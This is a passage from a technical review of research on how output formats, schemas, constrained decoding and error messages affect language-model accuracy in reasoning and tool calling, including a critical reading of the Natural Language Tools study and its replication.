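GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%, so its loss must have another cause. The 19-point gap between JSON and matched prose is the experiment's best evidence that reasoning and formatting compete.

The size of the template mattered more than the use of JSON. With a light template, which had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, neither noticeably worse than in free text. With the full template, they scored 55.3% and 36.3% in the same series of tests.

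Fan concludes that a format hurts a model only when the model is near its limits. The evidence for stronger models is less solid than the table suggests. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the full JSON template, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run of that series, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic's service ran the model. But if such a change affects only the scores with the full template, Sonnet may not handle that format reliably.

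The results for Claude Opus 4.7 are also uncertain. JSON lowered its score from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and by 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own, although the two combined are (*p* = 0.024). Fan labels the combined analysis exploratory, and the result is no longer significant when a third, much harder benchmark is added.

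### Does the loss come from asking for a format or enforcing it?

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared replies in four formats with free text. It tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic, and some of them on writing. All six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, but accuracy was 57% without it and 56% with it. The distortion from masking is therefore real but seems to be a minor cause of these losses.

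The one large exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose mathematics score fell by 59 points when constrained decoding made it answer in XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." JSON had no such effect. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

Formatted replies were shorter than free text in 71% of cases, and answers were most likely to turn from right to wrong where the length had changed most. This suggests that models often reason less when they have to follow a format. The errors in Fan's study are consistent with this. Haiku solved 35 problems in free text that it failed in JSON, and in 20 of those failures it had skipped part of the reasoning.

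Three newer commercial models, Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. For Haiku 4.5, this seems to contradict Fan's result, probably because Lee and colleagues used simple schemas. Haiku also did well with a simple template in Fan's experiment.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found even less effect. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML (another notation for data), converting the same template from one format to the next. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, but these are only 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two combinations showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. In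 one of the two, YAML raised the letter-task score from 94.0% to 97.7%.

A nonsignificant result does not rule out a real effect, though. On questions about running computer systems, JSON raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25% to 33%, and even that difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored 94% or more in free text on three of the eight tasks, and Fan's results suggest that formats do little harm on such easy tasks. The two studies are compatible if the harm occurs mainly with difficult problems and large templates. Yuan and colleagues also found effects more often in small models (7 of 24 cases), while OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently resilient.

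### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If models do worse because they reason and format at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Fan told the models to solve each problem in free text and then put the solution into JSON. In this series, Haiku scored 54.3% with the full JSON template and 82.0% when it formatted afterward, recovering 80% of its loss. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, recovering 87% of its loss.

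The delay may not explain all of the improvement, because the second step also required a much smaller JSON object than the full template did. Both models did at least as well with the light template and no delay, so for these problems, cutting unnecessary fields worked about as well as adding a separate formatting step.

Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence for separating reasoning from formatting, because their schemas were simple to begin with. They had each open model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second call. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026)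 propose a single call in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software then switches to constrained decoding.

### What carries over to tool calls

Solving a mathematics problem inside a JSON object is very different from naming a function. A competition problem can take hundreds of tokens of working, while a call to `refund_count` needs a name and four short arguments. Choosing a tool from a list is closer to classification, where Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often did well. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, because the constraints there help define a correct call, not just its presentation.

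*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) offers a more direct test, on 89 cases where the right decision was to call a tool. With reasoning turned off, the model decided correctly in 62.9% of cases when it answered with a single token and 50.6% when it wrote JSON. With reasoning turned on, it was right over 93% of the time in both formats, and the study detected no difference between them. The paper attributes the first gap to how it presented the cases, not to a general effect of JSON. If a loss of accuracy from strict formatting explains the advantage that Johnson and colleagues report for plain-language tool selection, that advantage should therefore be largest for models that don't reason before they choose.

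Forcing a model to make a function call can greatly reduce its accuracy when it has to work something out first. Fan required GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers to the hard mathematics problems through a function call, and the model wrote only the call's arguments, with no working beforehand. Its accuracy fell from 60% in free text to 10%. The restriction to JSON syntax can't account for most of that drop, since the model scored 51% in a JSON mode that required no particular fields. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini usually skipped it and scored 57%. GPT-4o usually wrote some text as well as making the call, and scored 57%, about the same as in free text. Haiku scored 88% through Anthropic's interface, which lets a model write text before a tool call.

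The refund call takes a little reasoning too, because the model has to turn "last week" into dates. A developer can let the model write out that reasoning before it makes the call.

Filling in arguments also resembles information extraction, where a model pulls particular facts out of a text. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) found that changing only the output format sometimes shifted extraction scores by over 40%, but no format was consistently best. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's performance with function calling usually did not differ significantly from its performance with free text. Function calling did better than a written request for a structured format on five of their eight tasks.

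Small models can get even simple arguments wrong under constrained decoding. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When only the prompt asked for JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. When constrained decoding enforced the same schema, every call was valid but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only mistake was the length of the meeting, such as booking 180 minutes instead of the requested 30. Enforcement did only harm here, because the model already wrote valid JSON without it. In Ray's other tests, enforcement made another small model, SmolLM2, more accurate, because its JSON was poor without it.

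## Does replacing JSON with plain words make tool choice more accurate?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on tool calling. In the main one, Johnson and colleagues tested Natural Language Tools (NLT), the yes/no method they proposed in October 2025, and reported that it raised the accuracy of tool choice from 69.1% to 87.5%. A July 2026 replication also found a gain. But NLT changes more than the format, and technical problems with a few models probably account for much of the average gain in the replication and perhaps some of the gain in the original.

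### How the method works

NLT splits the job between two model calls. In the first call, a model known as the selector does nothing but choose tools. Its prompt states its role and purpose, lists the tools with a description of when to use each one, explains the layout of the reply, and gives an example. For a chain of shops, a shortened prompt without the example could read:

```
You assist a support agent for a chain of shops. Decide which of
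these topics are relevant to the customer's message.

Refund status (whether or when a refund will arrive)
Opening hours (when a shop is open, including holidays)
Talk to a human (explicit requests for a member of staff)

First think about which topics are relevant. Then write the name of
every topic, followed by YES or NO. End with "Assessment finished."
```

Suppose a customer writes that a refund hasn't arrived and asks whether the Berlin shop is open on Sunday. The selector might reply:

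```
Thinking: The customer is waiting for a refund and asks about Sunday.
Refund status – YES
Opening hours – YES
Talk to a human – NO
Assessment finished.
```

A parser searches the reply for each tool's name and runs the function for every tool marked YES. In the second call, a model receives the results and writes the answer to the customer.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that NLT has drawbacks. With ordinary tool calling, a model that needs no tool can answer immediately, but NLT always takes two model calls. Because the tool list is part of the prompt, changing one tool means editing the prompt, and models can be sensitive to small edits. The reply also grows with the number of tools, so an agent with 200 tools would have to write 200 lines to choose one.

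### The original experiment

The experiment compared NLT with the built-in tool calling of ten models in two scenarios. One was customer service for a fictional music venue, with seven tools, and the other was mental health support, with eight. Johnson and colleagues wrote 16 messages for each scenario and decided in advance which tools each message required. Six of the 32 messages required no tool, 12 required one and 14 required at least two. A licensed psychologist checked the answers that involved self-harm or a crisis.

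None of the tools took arguments. In each trial, the model saw one message with no earlier conversation, and its choice counted as correct only if it matched the expected set of tools exactly. The prompt had two versions, and each model received every message five times per version in each format, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in total.

| | Structured calls | NLT |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 69.1% | 87.5% |
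| Five open-weight models | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| Five closed models | 79.6% | 90.2% |

(Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or a partner's.)

Every model did better with NLT. GPT-5 gained 6 points, Llama 4 Scout gained 33, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained 50. The median gain was about 14 points. Without Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout, the average gain would have been about 12.

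For the second version of the prompt, GPT-5 nano reworded the instructions and tool descriptions to check whether wording affected the results. NLT's gain over structured calls shrank from 21.2 percentage points to 15.4. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 85.3%, while structured calls rose slightly, from about 68% to 70%. The original wording therefore suited NLT better, but most of the gain remained after the rewording.

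Johnson and colleagues also report a 70% drop in variance, from 0.0411 to 0.0121, and conclude that NLT makes tool calls more predictable. These numbers match their per-model figures only if variance means the spread of accuracy across all 40 combinations of model, scenario and prompt version. More than half of the spread with structured calls comes from Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout, which both scored below 40%. Much of the drop therefore comes from weak models catching up with strong ones. Nine of the ten models did vary less across scenarios and prompts with NLT, but the figures don't measure whether a model makes the same choice when it sees the same message twice.

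Three other models used only NLT because their built-in tool calling either did not exist at the time or could not make several calls at once. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94%, GPT-OSS 120B 91% and GPT-OSS 20B 83%. Whatever caused the main result, NLT has the practical advantage that any model able to follow a simple layout can use it.

### Five possible explanations

Johnson and colleagues suggest five reasons for the gain:

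- **Format:** the model doesn't have to control syntax while it chooses.
- **Task:** the selector doesn't also have to write the reply to the user.
- **Training:** models have seen far more ordinary text than structured calls.
- **Listing:** writing out every tool's name makes the model consider every tool.
- **Length:** the prompt is shorter, and models often do worse with longer prompts.

The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, but some fit it better than others. A call without arguments contains little besides the function's name, so there is hardly any syntax to control, and the research on how format affects performance found little harm from simple formats on easy tasks. The task explanation doesn't fit at all, because the prompts for structured calls also told the model only to choose tools, so neither condition required a reply to the user.

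Training could explain why open-weight models gained more, if their developers do less to teach them structured calls. Models with a lot of this training may well do better with built-in tool calling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* reports that the model's pass rate on a benchmark of real software bugs was 2% higher when it received tools through the service's dedicated field than when developers pasted the schemas into the prompt. Both conditions used schemas, so this didn't test plain words, and OpenAI was testing its own product. Telling the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate more, by 4%.

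Some direct evidence suggests that the gain comes from listing every tool. Johnson and colleagues found that messages requiring several tools failed more often with structured calls than with NLT. A model that makes structured calls can stop after the first suitable tool, whereas NLT's yes/no list makes it decide about each one. If this explains the gain, plain words contribute little to it, because a JSON object can also list every tool.

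The failures on messages that require several tools may also come from some models' tendency to call one tool, read the result and then call the next. That works in an agent's normal loop, but this experiment scored only the first reply, so a model that worked this way would fail all 14 of those messages. Johnson and colleagues chose models that can make several calls at once, but those models may not always do so.

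### What else differed between the conditions

NLT differs from ordinary tool calling in four ways. It uses a separate selector, asks for reasoning before the choice, lists every tool and drops JSON. The prompts for structured calls also included a selector role and an instruction to reason first, which helps control for the first two differences. It is unclear how often the models followed that instruction, since GPT-4o-mini skipped its working in Fan's experiment when it had to make a function call. Even if every model reasoned first, NLT still changed two things at once by listing every tool and dropping JSON, so the experiment doesn't show that natural language alone caused the gain.

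The instructions also set different standards for choosing a tool. The NLT prompts had the model judge whether a topic had come up or was relevant, while the structured prompts limited function calls to topics that were "clearly mentioned". Some of the expected answers need the looser standard. In one message, a customer complains that lawn seats are expensive and wishes they cost less, and the expected answer is the discounts tool, although the customer never mentions a discount. In another, a person feels trapped and can't see a future, and the expected answer is the safety tool. A model that took "clearly mentioned" literally would fail both. Getting two more of the 32 messages right would be enough to produce GPT-5's entire gain of 6.25 percentage points, though this doesn't prove that the wording caused it.

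The tool descriptions were almost the same in both conditions, but they seem to fit NLT better. One includes the advice that the model "May need to say YES" to another tool, which makes no sense in a structured call. In one of the reworded structured prompts, the tool for recalling an earlier conversation also has the website tool's description by mistake. This probably had a limited effect, since structured calls did slightly better overall with the reworded prompts.

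The function names may also have confused some models. The structured prompts called the tools "checking functions" and gave them names such as `check_safety_call`. This wording could suggest that the function does the checking itself, which could lead a model to call it whenever it was unsure. The NLT list did not use the `check_` prefix.

### Where the token saving comes from

NLT reduced average tokens per trial from 1,319 to 905. Input fell from 1,070 to 563 tokens, while output rose from 248 to 342 because each reply names every tool. Johnson and colleagues attribute the drop in input mainly to the absence of JSON formatting.

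Much of the 507-token difference probably comes from repeated tool descriptions. In the structured condition, the system prompt contained every tool description, and the software sent the descriptions again as function definitions. OpenAI bills function definitions as input, so the token counts for its models would have included each description twice. The descriptions for a scenario average about 180 words, which is probably between 200 and 300 tokens, so the duplicates could account for about half of the difference.

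If an output token costs three times as much as an input token, NLT's selection calls cost about 12% less than the structured ones. Removing 250 duplicate tokens from the structured prompts would eliminate that saving. The token counts also leave out the second model call that NLT needs even when no tool is relevant.

### How much can 32 messages show?

The 6,400 trials consist of the same 32 messages repeated many times, so they show how reliably a model handles those messages but provide little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

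Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one case, a customer's T-shirt hasn't arrived after two weeks, and the expected answer is to choose only the tool for past purchases, although the website tool's description includes order tracking. A model that chooses both tools fails the trial. In another, a person considers lying on a tax return because of money problems, and the expected answer is to end the conversation. Such cases affect both formats, but they could easily favour one if its prompt makes the model slightly more or less willing to choose a tool.

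The experiment also can't show whether NLT reduces wrong argument values, a common error in tool calls, because none of its tools took arguments. Johnson and colleagues say NLT could be extended to arguments, but they didn't test it.

### The replication

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with their own software in January and February 2026, running 8,560 trials across 14 models. They used the same messages and tool descriptions as the original, so their experiment tests whether the result holds with new software and some different models, but not whether it applies to new tasks.

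| | Structured calls | NLT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 51.9% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy after correction | 47.4% | 62.3% |
| Errors | 755 | 51 |

An error here means that the service running the model failed or the software could not read the reply, not that the model chose wrongly. Somma and colleagues first calculated accuracy only over trials without errors. They then changed the accuracy to zero for any condition in which at least 70 of the 80 trials had errors. Otherwise, a model that had errors in 76 trials and chose correctly in the other four would score 100%.

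After the correction, 11 of the 14 models did better with NLT. Kimi K2 did 0.6 points worse, GPT-OSS 120B 6.4 points worse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.7 points worse. The gain was 16.4 points with the original prompts and 13.4 with the reworded ones.

The replication found higher variance with NLT (0.1913) than with structured calls (0.1702). These figures are on a different scale from the original ones and probably describe the spread of single right-or-wrong results. Somma and colleagues note that total failures distort the comparison, because a model that always scores zero has no variance.

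### Which models produced the errors?

Somma and colleagues consider the 93% reduction in errors their most important result for people who build agents. But two models, Mistral 7B (320 failures in 320 trials) and Qwen3-VL (307 in 320), produced 627 of the 755 errors with structured calls. The other 12 models made 128 errors in total with structured calls and at most 51 with NLT, which is still a reduction of at least 60%, but seven of the 14 models made no errors in either format.

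Somma and colleagues report that Mistral 7B has no built-in tool calling, so its complete failure with structured calls is unsurprising. The failure is a good reason not to use structured calls with that model, but it isn't evidence about models that support them. The Qwen3-VL results are harder to interpret. Somma and colleagues attribute most of both models' failures to invalid JSON, but they also say the Qwen3-VL service was not always available, and they have NLT results for only one of that model's four conditions.

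The correction depends almost entirely on Qwen3-VL. Before the correction, the model's structured calls averaged 60.7% accuracy, based on only 13 trials that worked. Scoring the model's structured calls as zero raises NLT's overall gain from 10.4 to 14.9 points. This is reasonable if the model couldn't write the calls, but not if the service caused the failures.

The concentration of errors in two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, also undermines a calculation about longer tasks. Somma and colleagues conclude that structured calls would normally cause at least one failure in a workflow with 24 tool calls. The error rate across all their structured trials was 17%, which would mean about four failures per workflow. Without those two models, it was 3.4%, or about 0.8 failures. Somma and colleagues also write that NLT keeps a lower error rate even with GPT-5, but GPT-5 had no errors in either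 format.

### Claude's 18.8%

Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most in the replication, scoring 18.8% with structured calls and 61.9% with NLT. In the original experiment, it scored 85.3% with structured calls.

Claude's low score is much more likely to come from a fault in the connection between the model and the test software than from a real weakness in Claude. Six of the 32 messages required no tool, and 6 out of 32 is 18.75%, exactly the score that Somma and colleagues report. Software that never registered a tool call from Claude would produce this score, because it would mark those six messages correct and all the others wrong. It would not report an error, because a reply without a tool call is valid. Somma and colleagues mention how they accessed the model as a possible factor, but they keep the result in the average.

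Without Claude, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, the remaining 11 models gained about 5 points on average. A fair comparison should also leave out suspicious results that count against NLT. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.0% with NLT in the original but only 48.3% in the replication, again without any errors. Excluding it as well raises the average gain to about 9 points.

Seven models used both formats in both experiments:

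| Model | Original, structured | Original, NLT | Replication, structured | Replication, NLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 94.1% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4% | 94.7% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 95.0% | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 92.2% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.6% | 82.5% | 59.4% | 79.1% |
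| Kimi K2 | 39.7% | 90.0% | 67.8% | 67.2% |

The replication supports the original result for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 nano, which each gained about 20 points from NLT. But the original's largest gain, 50 points for Kimi K2, disappeared. Kimi K2's accuracy with structured calls was 39.7% in the original and 67.8% in the replication. The two teams accessed the model through different services, so the original 39.7% score may also have reflected a technical problem.

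All seven models did worse with NLT in the replication than in the original, by 2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and up to 47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is the parser, which Somma and colleagues wrote themselves and admit may miss unusual replies. If a model put YES in bold, for example, a parser might overlook it and treat the tool as rejected, and the model would fail the trial without producing an error. A plain-word format therefore also needs a careful parser, and a parsing mistake may be less obvious than a rejected JSON call.

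Somma and colleagues attribute the smaller overall gain to adding new leading models with better training in structured calls, naming GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the original experiment also included all three, and there they gained between 6 and 12 points, so their presence can't explain the difference.

The claim that reasoning models benefit especially from NLT is also weak. It is based mainly on DeepSeek-R1, which scored 31.0% with structured calls and 55.0% with NLT. Kraishan observed that this model tends to write tool calls in the body of its message, which could explain its low score with structured calls. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, gained only 1.6 points.

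### Who ran the experiments, and on which models?

Both teams work for companies with an interest in the subject. Johnson and colleagues are from PokketCoach, which makes the coaching app Pokket. In *Making Tool Calling Safer and More Reliable*, Johnson writes that the company has since applied NLT and similar changes across its own system. Plante is chief executive and Somma is chief technology officer of Sage.is, which sells AI services. The replication ran on Sage.is's platform, and The Study, a girls' school in Montreal, paid for it. These ties don't make the results wrong, and both teams published their prompts or messages. Somma and colleagues also released their code and raw results, so someone else could check what happened to Claude's calls.

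The models' age is a bigger limitation, since all of them date from 2025 or earlier and OpenAI now uses GPT-6 Astra in its function-calling examples. Companies have kept training models on tool use since then, which could reduce NLT's advantage.

The little evidence on newer models is mixed. In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, Bölük (2026) had models open a keypad lock with a five-digit code, letting them test individual digits and try the full code twice. Four interfaces used structured calls, and a fifth used a short text notation in which `2=7` after a magnifying-glass emoji meant "test whether the second digit is 7". Claude Opus could win all ten games with structured calls, as it did with the text notation, but it used two to three times as many tokens. Luna, a less capable model, won only seven out of ten with a structured design that packed the position and digit into one number.

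The test covered ten games per design, with only two actions to choose from. The notation is closer to a tiny formal language than to ordinary words, so the result is better evidence for simple formats than for natural-language ones. Bölük uses structured calls for real work and thinks they are more convenient once an agent has ten tools.

Newer models can also be worse than older ones at a particular structured call. *Better Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 added invented fields to the arguments of a file-editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed this way. But the arguments were lists of objects inside a JSON object, which is far more complicated than anything in the NLT experiments. Enforcing the schema more strictly also removed the problem.

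### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out whether plain words help, an experiment has to keep everything else the same. Patel and colleagues did this when they compared JSON calls with Python scripts. The task and the available functions stayed the same, and only the way of writing and running the calls changed. For tool choice, the missing condition is a JSON object with one true/false field for each tool:

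```json
{"thinking": "The customer is waiting for a refund and asks about Sunday.",
 "refund_status": true,
 "opening_hours": true,
 "talk_to_a_human": false}
```

This contains the same reasoning and the same three decisions as the yes/no list, in the same order. The only difference is the format. A complete experiment would need five conditions:

| Condition | Format | Tools named in the reply |
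|---|---|---|
| Yes/no list | Plain words | All |
| Names of chosen tools | Plain words | Chosen only |
| True/false fields | JSON | All |
| JSON array of names | JSON | Chosen only |
| Built-in tool calling | Structured calls | Chosen only |

Comparing the yes/no list with the true/false fields would show the effect of plain words, and comparing the true/false fields with the JSON array would show the effect of listing every tool. Comparing the array with built-in tool calling would show how much the results depend on the route through the model's service, where the problems with Claude and perhaps Kimi K2 seem to lie.

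Every condition should use the same instruction about when to choose a tool, and the model should see each description once. The researchers would also need to read a sample of raw replies from every model, especially any whose score matches the share of messages that require no tool.

The researchers would also need many more messages. If two formats gave different results on 15% of messages, the researchers would need about 470 distinct messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. That is almost 15 times as many as the two existing experiments used.

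Research on how output formats affect accuracy suggests that the true/false fields would do about as well as the yes/no list, at least with models that reason before they choose. If so, a developer could get most of NLT's advantage while keeping JSON. The schema could also require a value for every tool, so software would reject a reply that left one out.

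## Do strict schemas and error messages help an agent catch its mistakes?

The main advantage of a strict format is that software can reject bad output before it does anything. Suppose the agent misspells an argument in the refund call:

```json
{"name": "refund_count",
 "arguments": {"city": "Berlin", "min_amout": 100,
               "start": "2026-11-23", "end": "2026-11-29"}}
```

If the schema requires `min_amount` and forbids undeclared arguments, a validator will stop this call before it reaches the database. It can also return a message that locates the mistake:

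```
Unknown argument: min_amout
Missing argument: min_amount (number)
```

With a strict schema, an error message can let the agent correct one word and try again. A tool that accepts free text can't catch mistakes this way. If the agent asks it to "count the large refunds issued in Berlin last week", the request breaks no rule, so the tool has to guess what "large" means. If it guesses 500 euros, it returns a plausible number with no sign that anything went wrong.

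The schema has to be strict enough, though. JSON Schema, the usual notation for these rules, allows undeclared fields unless the author forbids them. If `min_amount` were also optional, the misspelt call would pass, and the function might ignore the unknown argument and count every refund.

A check's benefit depends on how many of the agent's mistakes it catches and how many of those the agent then fixes. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a design for small models that separates catching mistakes from fixing them. A validator compares each call with the tool's schema. Rejected calls go to a repair step, along with a list of missing fields, wrong types and values outside the permitted set. Because the bad calls never run, their error messages don't fill up the context and confuse the model later.

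### A controlled test of schemas

Sigdel and Baral set out to measure both effects in their pilot of March 2026. They wrote one contract for each tool and generated every description from it, so that all three versions contained the same information:

- prose documentation
- JSON Schema
- JSON Schema, plus error messages that identified the faulty field whenever a call failed validation

The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose or fix a software fault, using logs, measurements, configuration files and code. The researchers counted invalid calls, execution failures and valid calls that did not help with the task. They predicted that schemas would reduce invalid calls, that detailed error messages would help the agent recover from them, and that these messages would matter most when the agent had few steps.

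The experiment used only one model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, which dates from 2024. It covered eight tasks with three random seeds, three conditions and four budgets, for a total of 288 runs. Of these, 12 timed out, leaving 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
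| Valid but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result for invalid calls fits the first prediction. The other two predictions remain untested, because a model that never completes a task has no recoveries to compare.

The averages add up to about 6.9 calls per run with prose and 6.8 with a schema, so the schema seems mostly to have turned invalid calls into valid ones that were no more useful. The rise in unproductive calls therefore doesn't mean that schemas made the model's judgement worse. The two schema conditions have identical averages, which suggests that the detailed messages made no difference to this model. The design also included a comparison of generic, partial and full error messages, but the pilot has no results for it.

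The model had to write structured calls in all three conditions, and only the tool descriptions and error messages changed, so the study doesn't test natural-language calls either.

Larger models show the same gap between valid and correct calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that using software to force calls to match a schema did not change accuracy for Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share with the right function and arguments rose by only 5.5.

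### What should an error message contain?

An error message can locate a mistake, explain it or suggest a correction. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) compared these kinds of feedback in 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and software ran it. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four attempts in total.

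In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The basic error message was that command 1 (the second, counting from zero) was not allowed. More detailed versions repeated the rejected command, and the most detailed also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including taking the spork from the chest.

| Feedback | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
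|---|---|---|
| Basic message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. On a subset of 15 games, models that received the basic message without the list won no more games with eight attempts than with four. Prose and JSON feedback worked about equally well, so strict checking doesn't require a strict feedback format.

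The list helped the model by narrowing its choice to a dozen commands. A validator for the refund call could likewise list the valid argument names, but it can't list the amount the manager intended.

Both of those models date from 2024. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (September 2026), Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. They replayed tasks from a function-calling benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and varied only the text of the error message. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered, averaged over the five models.

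| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause | Cause and a fix using the agent's tools | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing argument | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong identifier | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

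The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call. A current model that misspells `min_amount` can probably find the mistake from a bare rejection, because it can compare its call with the schema. The two experiments are compatible if error messages help mainly when they contain information the agent can't already see. In the text games, that information was the list of valid commands. An agent also can't tell that its login has expired without an error message.

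Error messages can also do harm. Many tools are thin wrappers around services for human programmers, and their error messages are written for a reader who can open a terminal or a web page. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used tool servers. 949 of the messages included a next step, and half of those steps depended on information about the caller that the server could not have.

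Error messages that suggested a step the agent could not take reduced recovery most for the most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. When the login had expired and the message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials. When the message also included a terminal command the model had no way to run, it recovered in 6%, even though it had a login tool. GPT-5.5 fell only from 76% to 58%. When a small model deleted the suggested step before the agent saw the message, average recovery rose back to 82%.

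The rate-limit figures need more caution. In the test, repeating the call worked immediately, so stopping counted as a failure. On a real service, stopping at a rate limit or a refused permission is often right.

### A language with one form per operation

A strict form could also prevent mistakes by giving the model fewer ways to write the same thing. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, tested this idea with a new domain-specific language for transforming tables of data. In Anka, adding up the refunds over 100 euros would look roughly like this:

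```
STEP filter_large:
    FILTER refunds WHERE amount > 100 INTO large_refunds
STEP summarize:
    AGGREGATE large_refunds COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS total INTO summary
```

In Anka, each operation has only one form, uses English keywords and must name its result, while Python offers several ways to filter a table. No model had seen Anka in training, so the prompt taught it in about 100 lines. The Python prompt assumed the model already knew pandas, a common library for working with tables.

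The main model, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024, wrote ten programs per task in each language. A task counted as solved if at least half of its programs gave the right output. Almost all of the Anka programs (99.9%) parsed. A model can therefore write an unfamiliar language with almost no syntax errors if the language is small enough to explain in the prompt.

| Type of task | Tasks | Anka | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
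| Three to five operations in sequence | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Finance | 20 | 90% | 85% |
| Grouping, column calculations and text | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | 10 | 96.7% | 100% |
| Complex logic | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Overall | 80 | 95.8% | 91.2% |

The benchmark also has 20 tasks meant to trigger common errors. The published table has no row for them, and the overall figures match the average of the other 80 tasks.

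Anka's lead comes mostly from four of the ten multi-step tasks. If Anka and Python were equally good, four tasks on which they differed would all favour the same language one time in eight. GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, scored 86.7% with Anka and 60% with Python, which provides some support for the lead, but it was tested on the same ten tasks.

The explanation is plausible. In 42% of the Python errors that Al Mazrouei analysed, the model reused a variable name and lost an earlier result. Another 31% were operations in the wrong order, and the rest came from chaining several operations together. But a Python prompt could also include instructions to give each result a new name and do one operation at a time. Without a comparison against such a prompt, it is unclear whether the improvement requires a new language.

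The models received no error messages in the experiment, so any advantage came from preventing mistakes rather than repairing them. The syntax also would not prevent a wrong value. For example, if the refunds table holds amounts in cents, the program above is valid Anka but gives the wrong total.

### Errors that a person can find

A strict form may make errors easier to find even when software can't detect them. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with business questions, such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half. The goal was to answer each question with an interactive page of sliders and charts.

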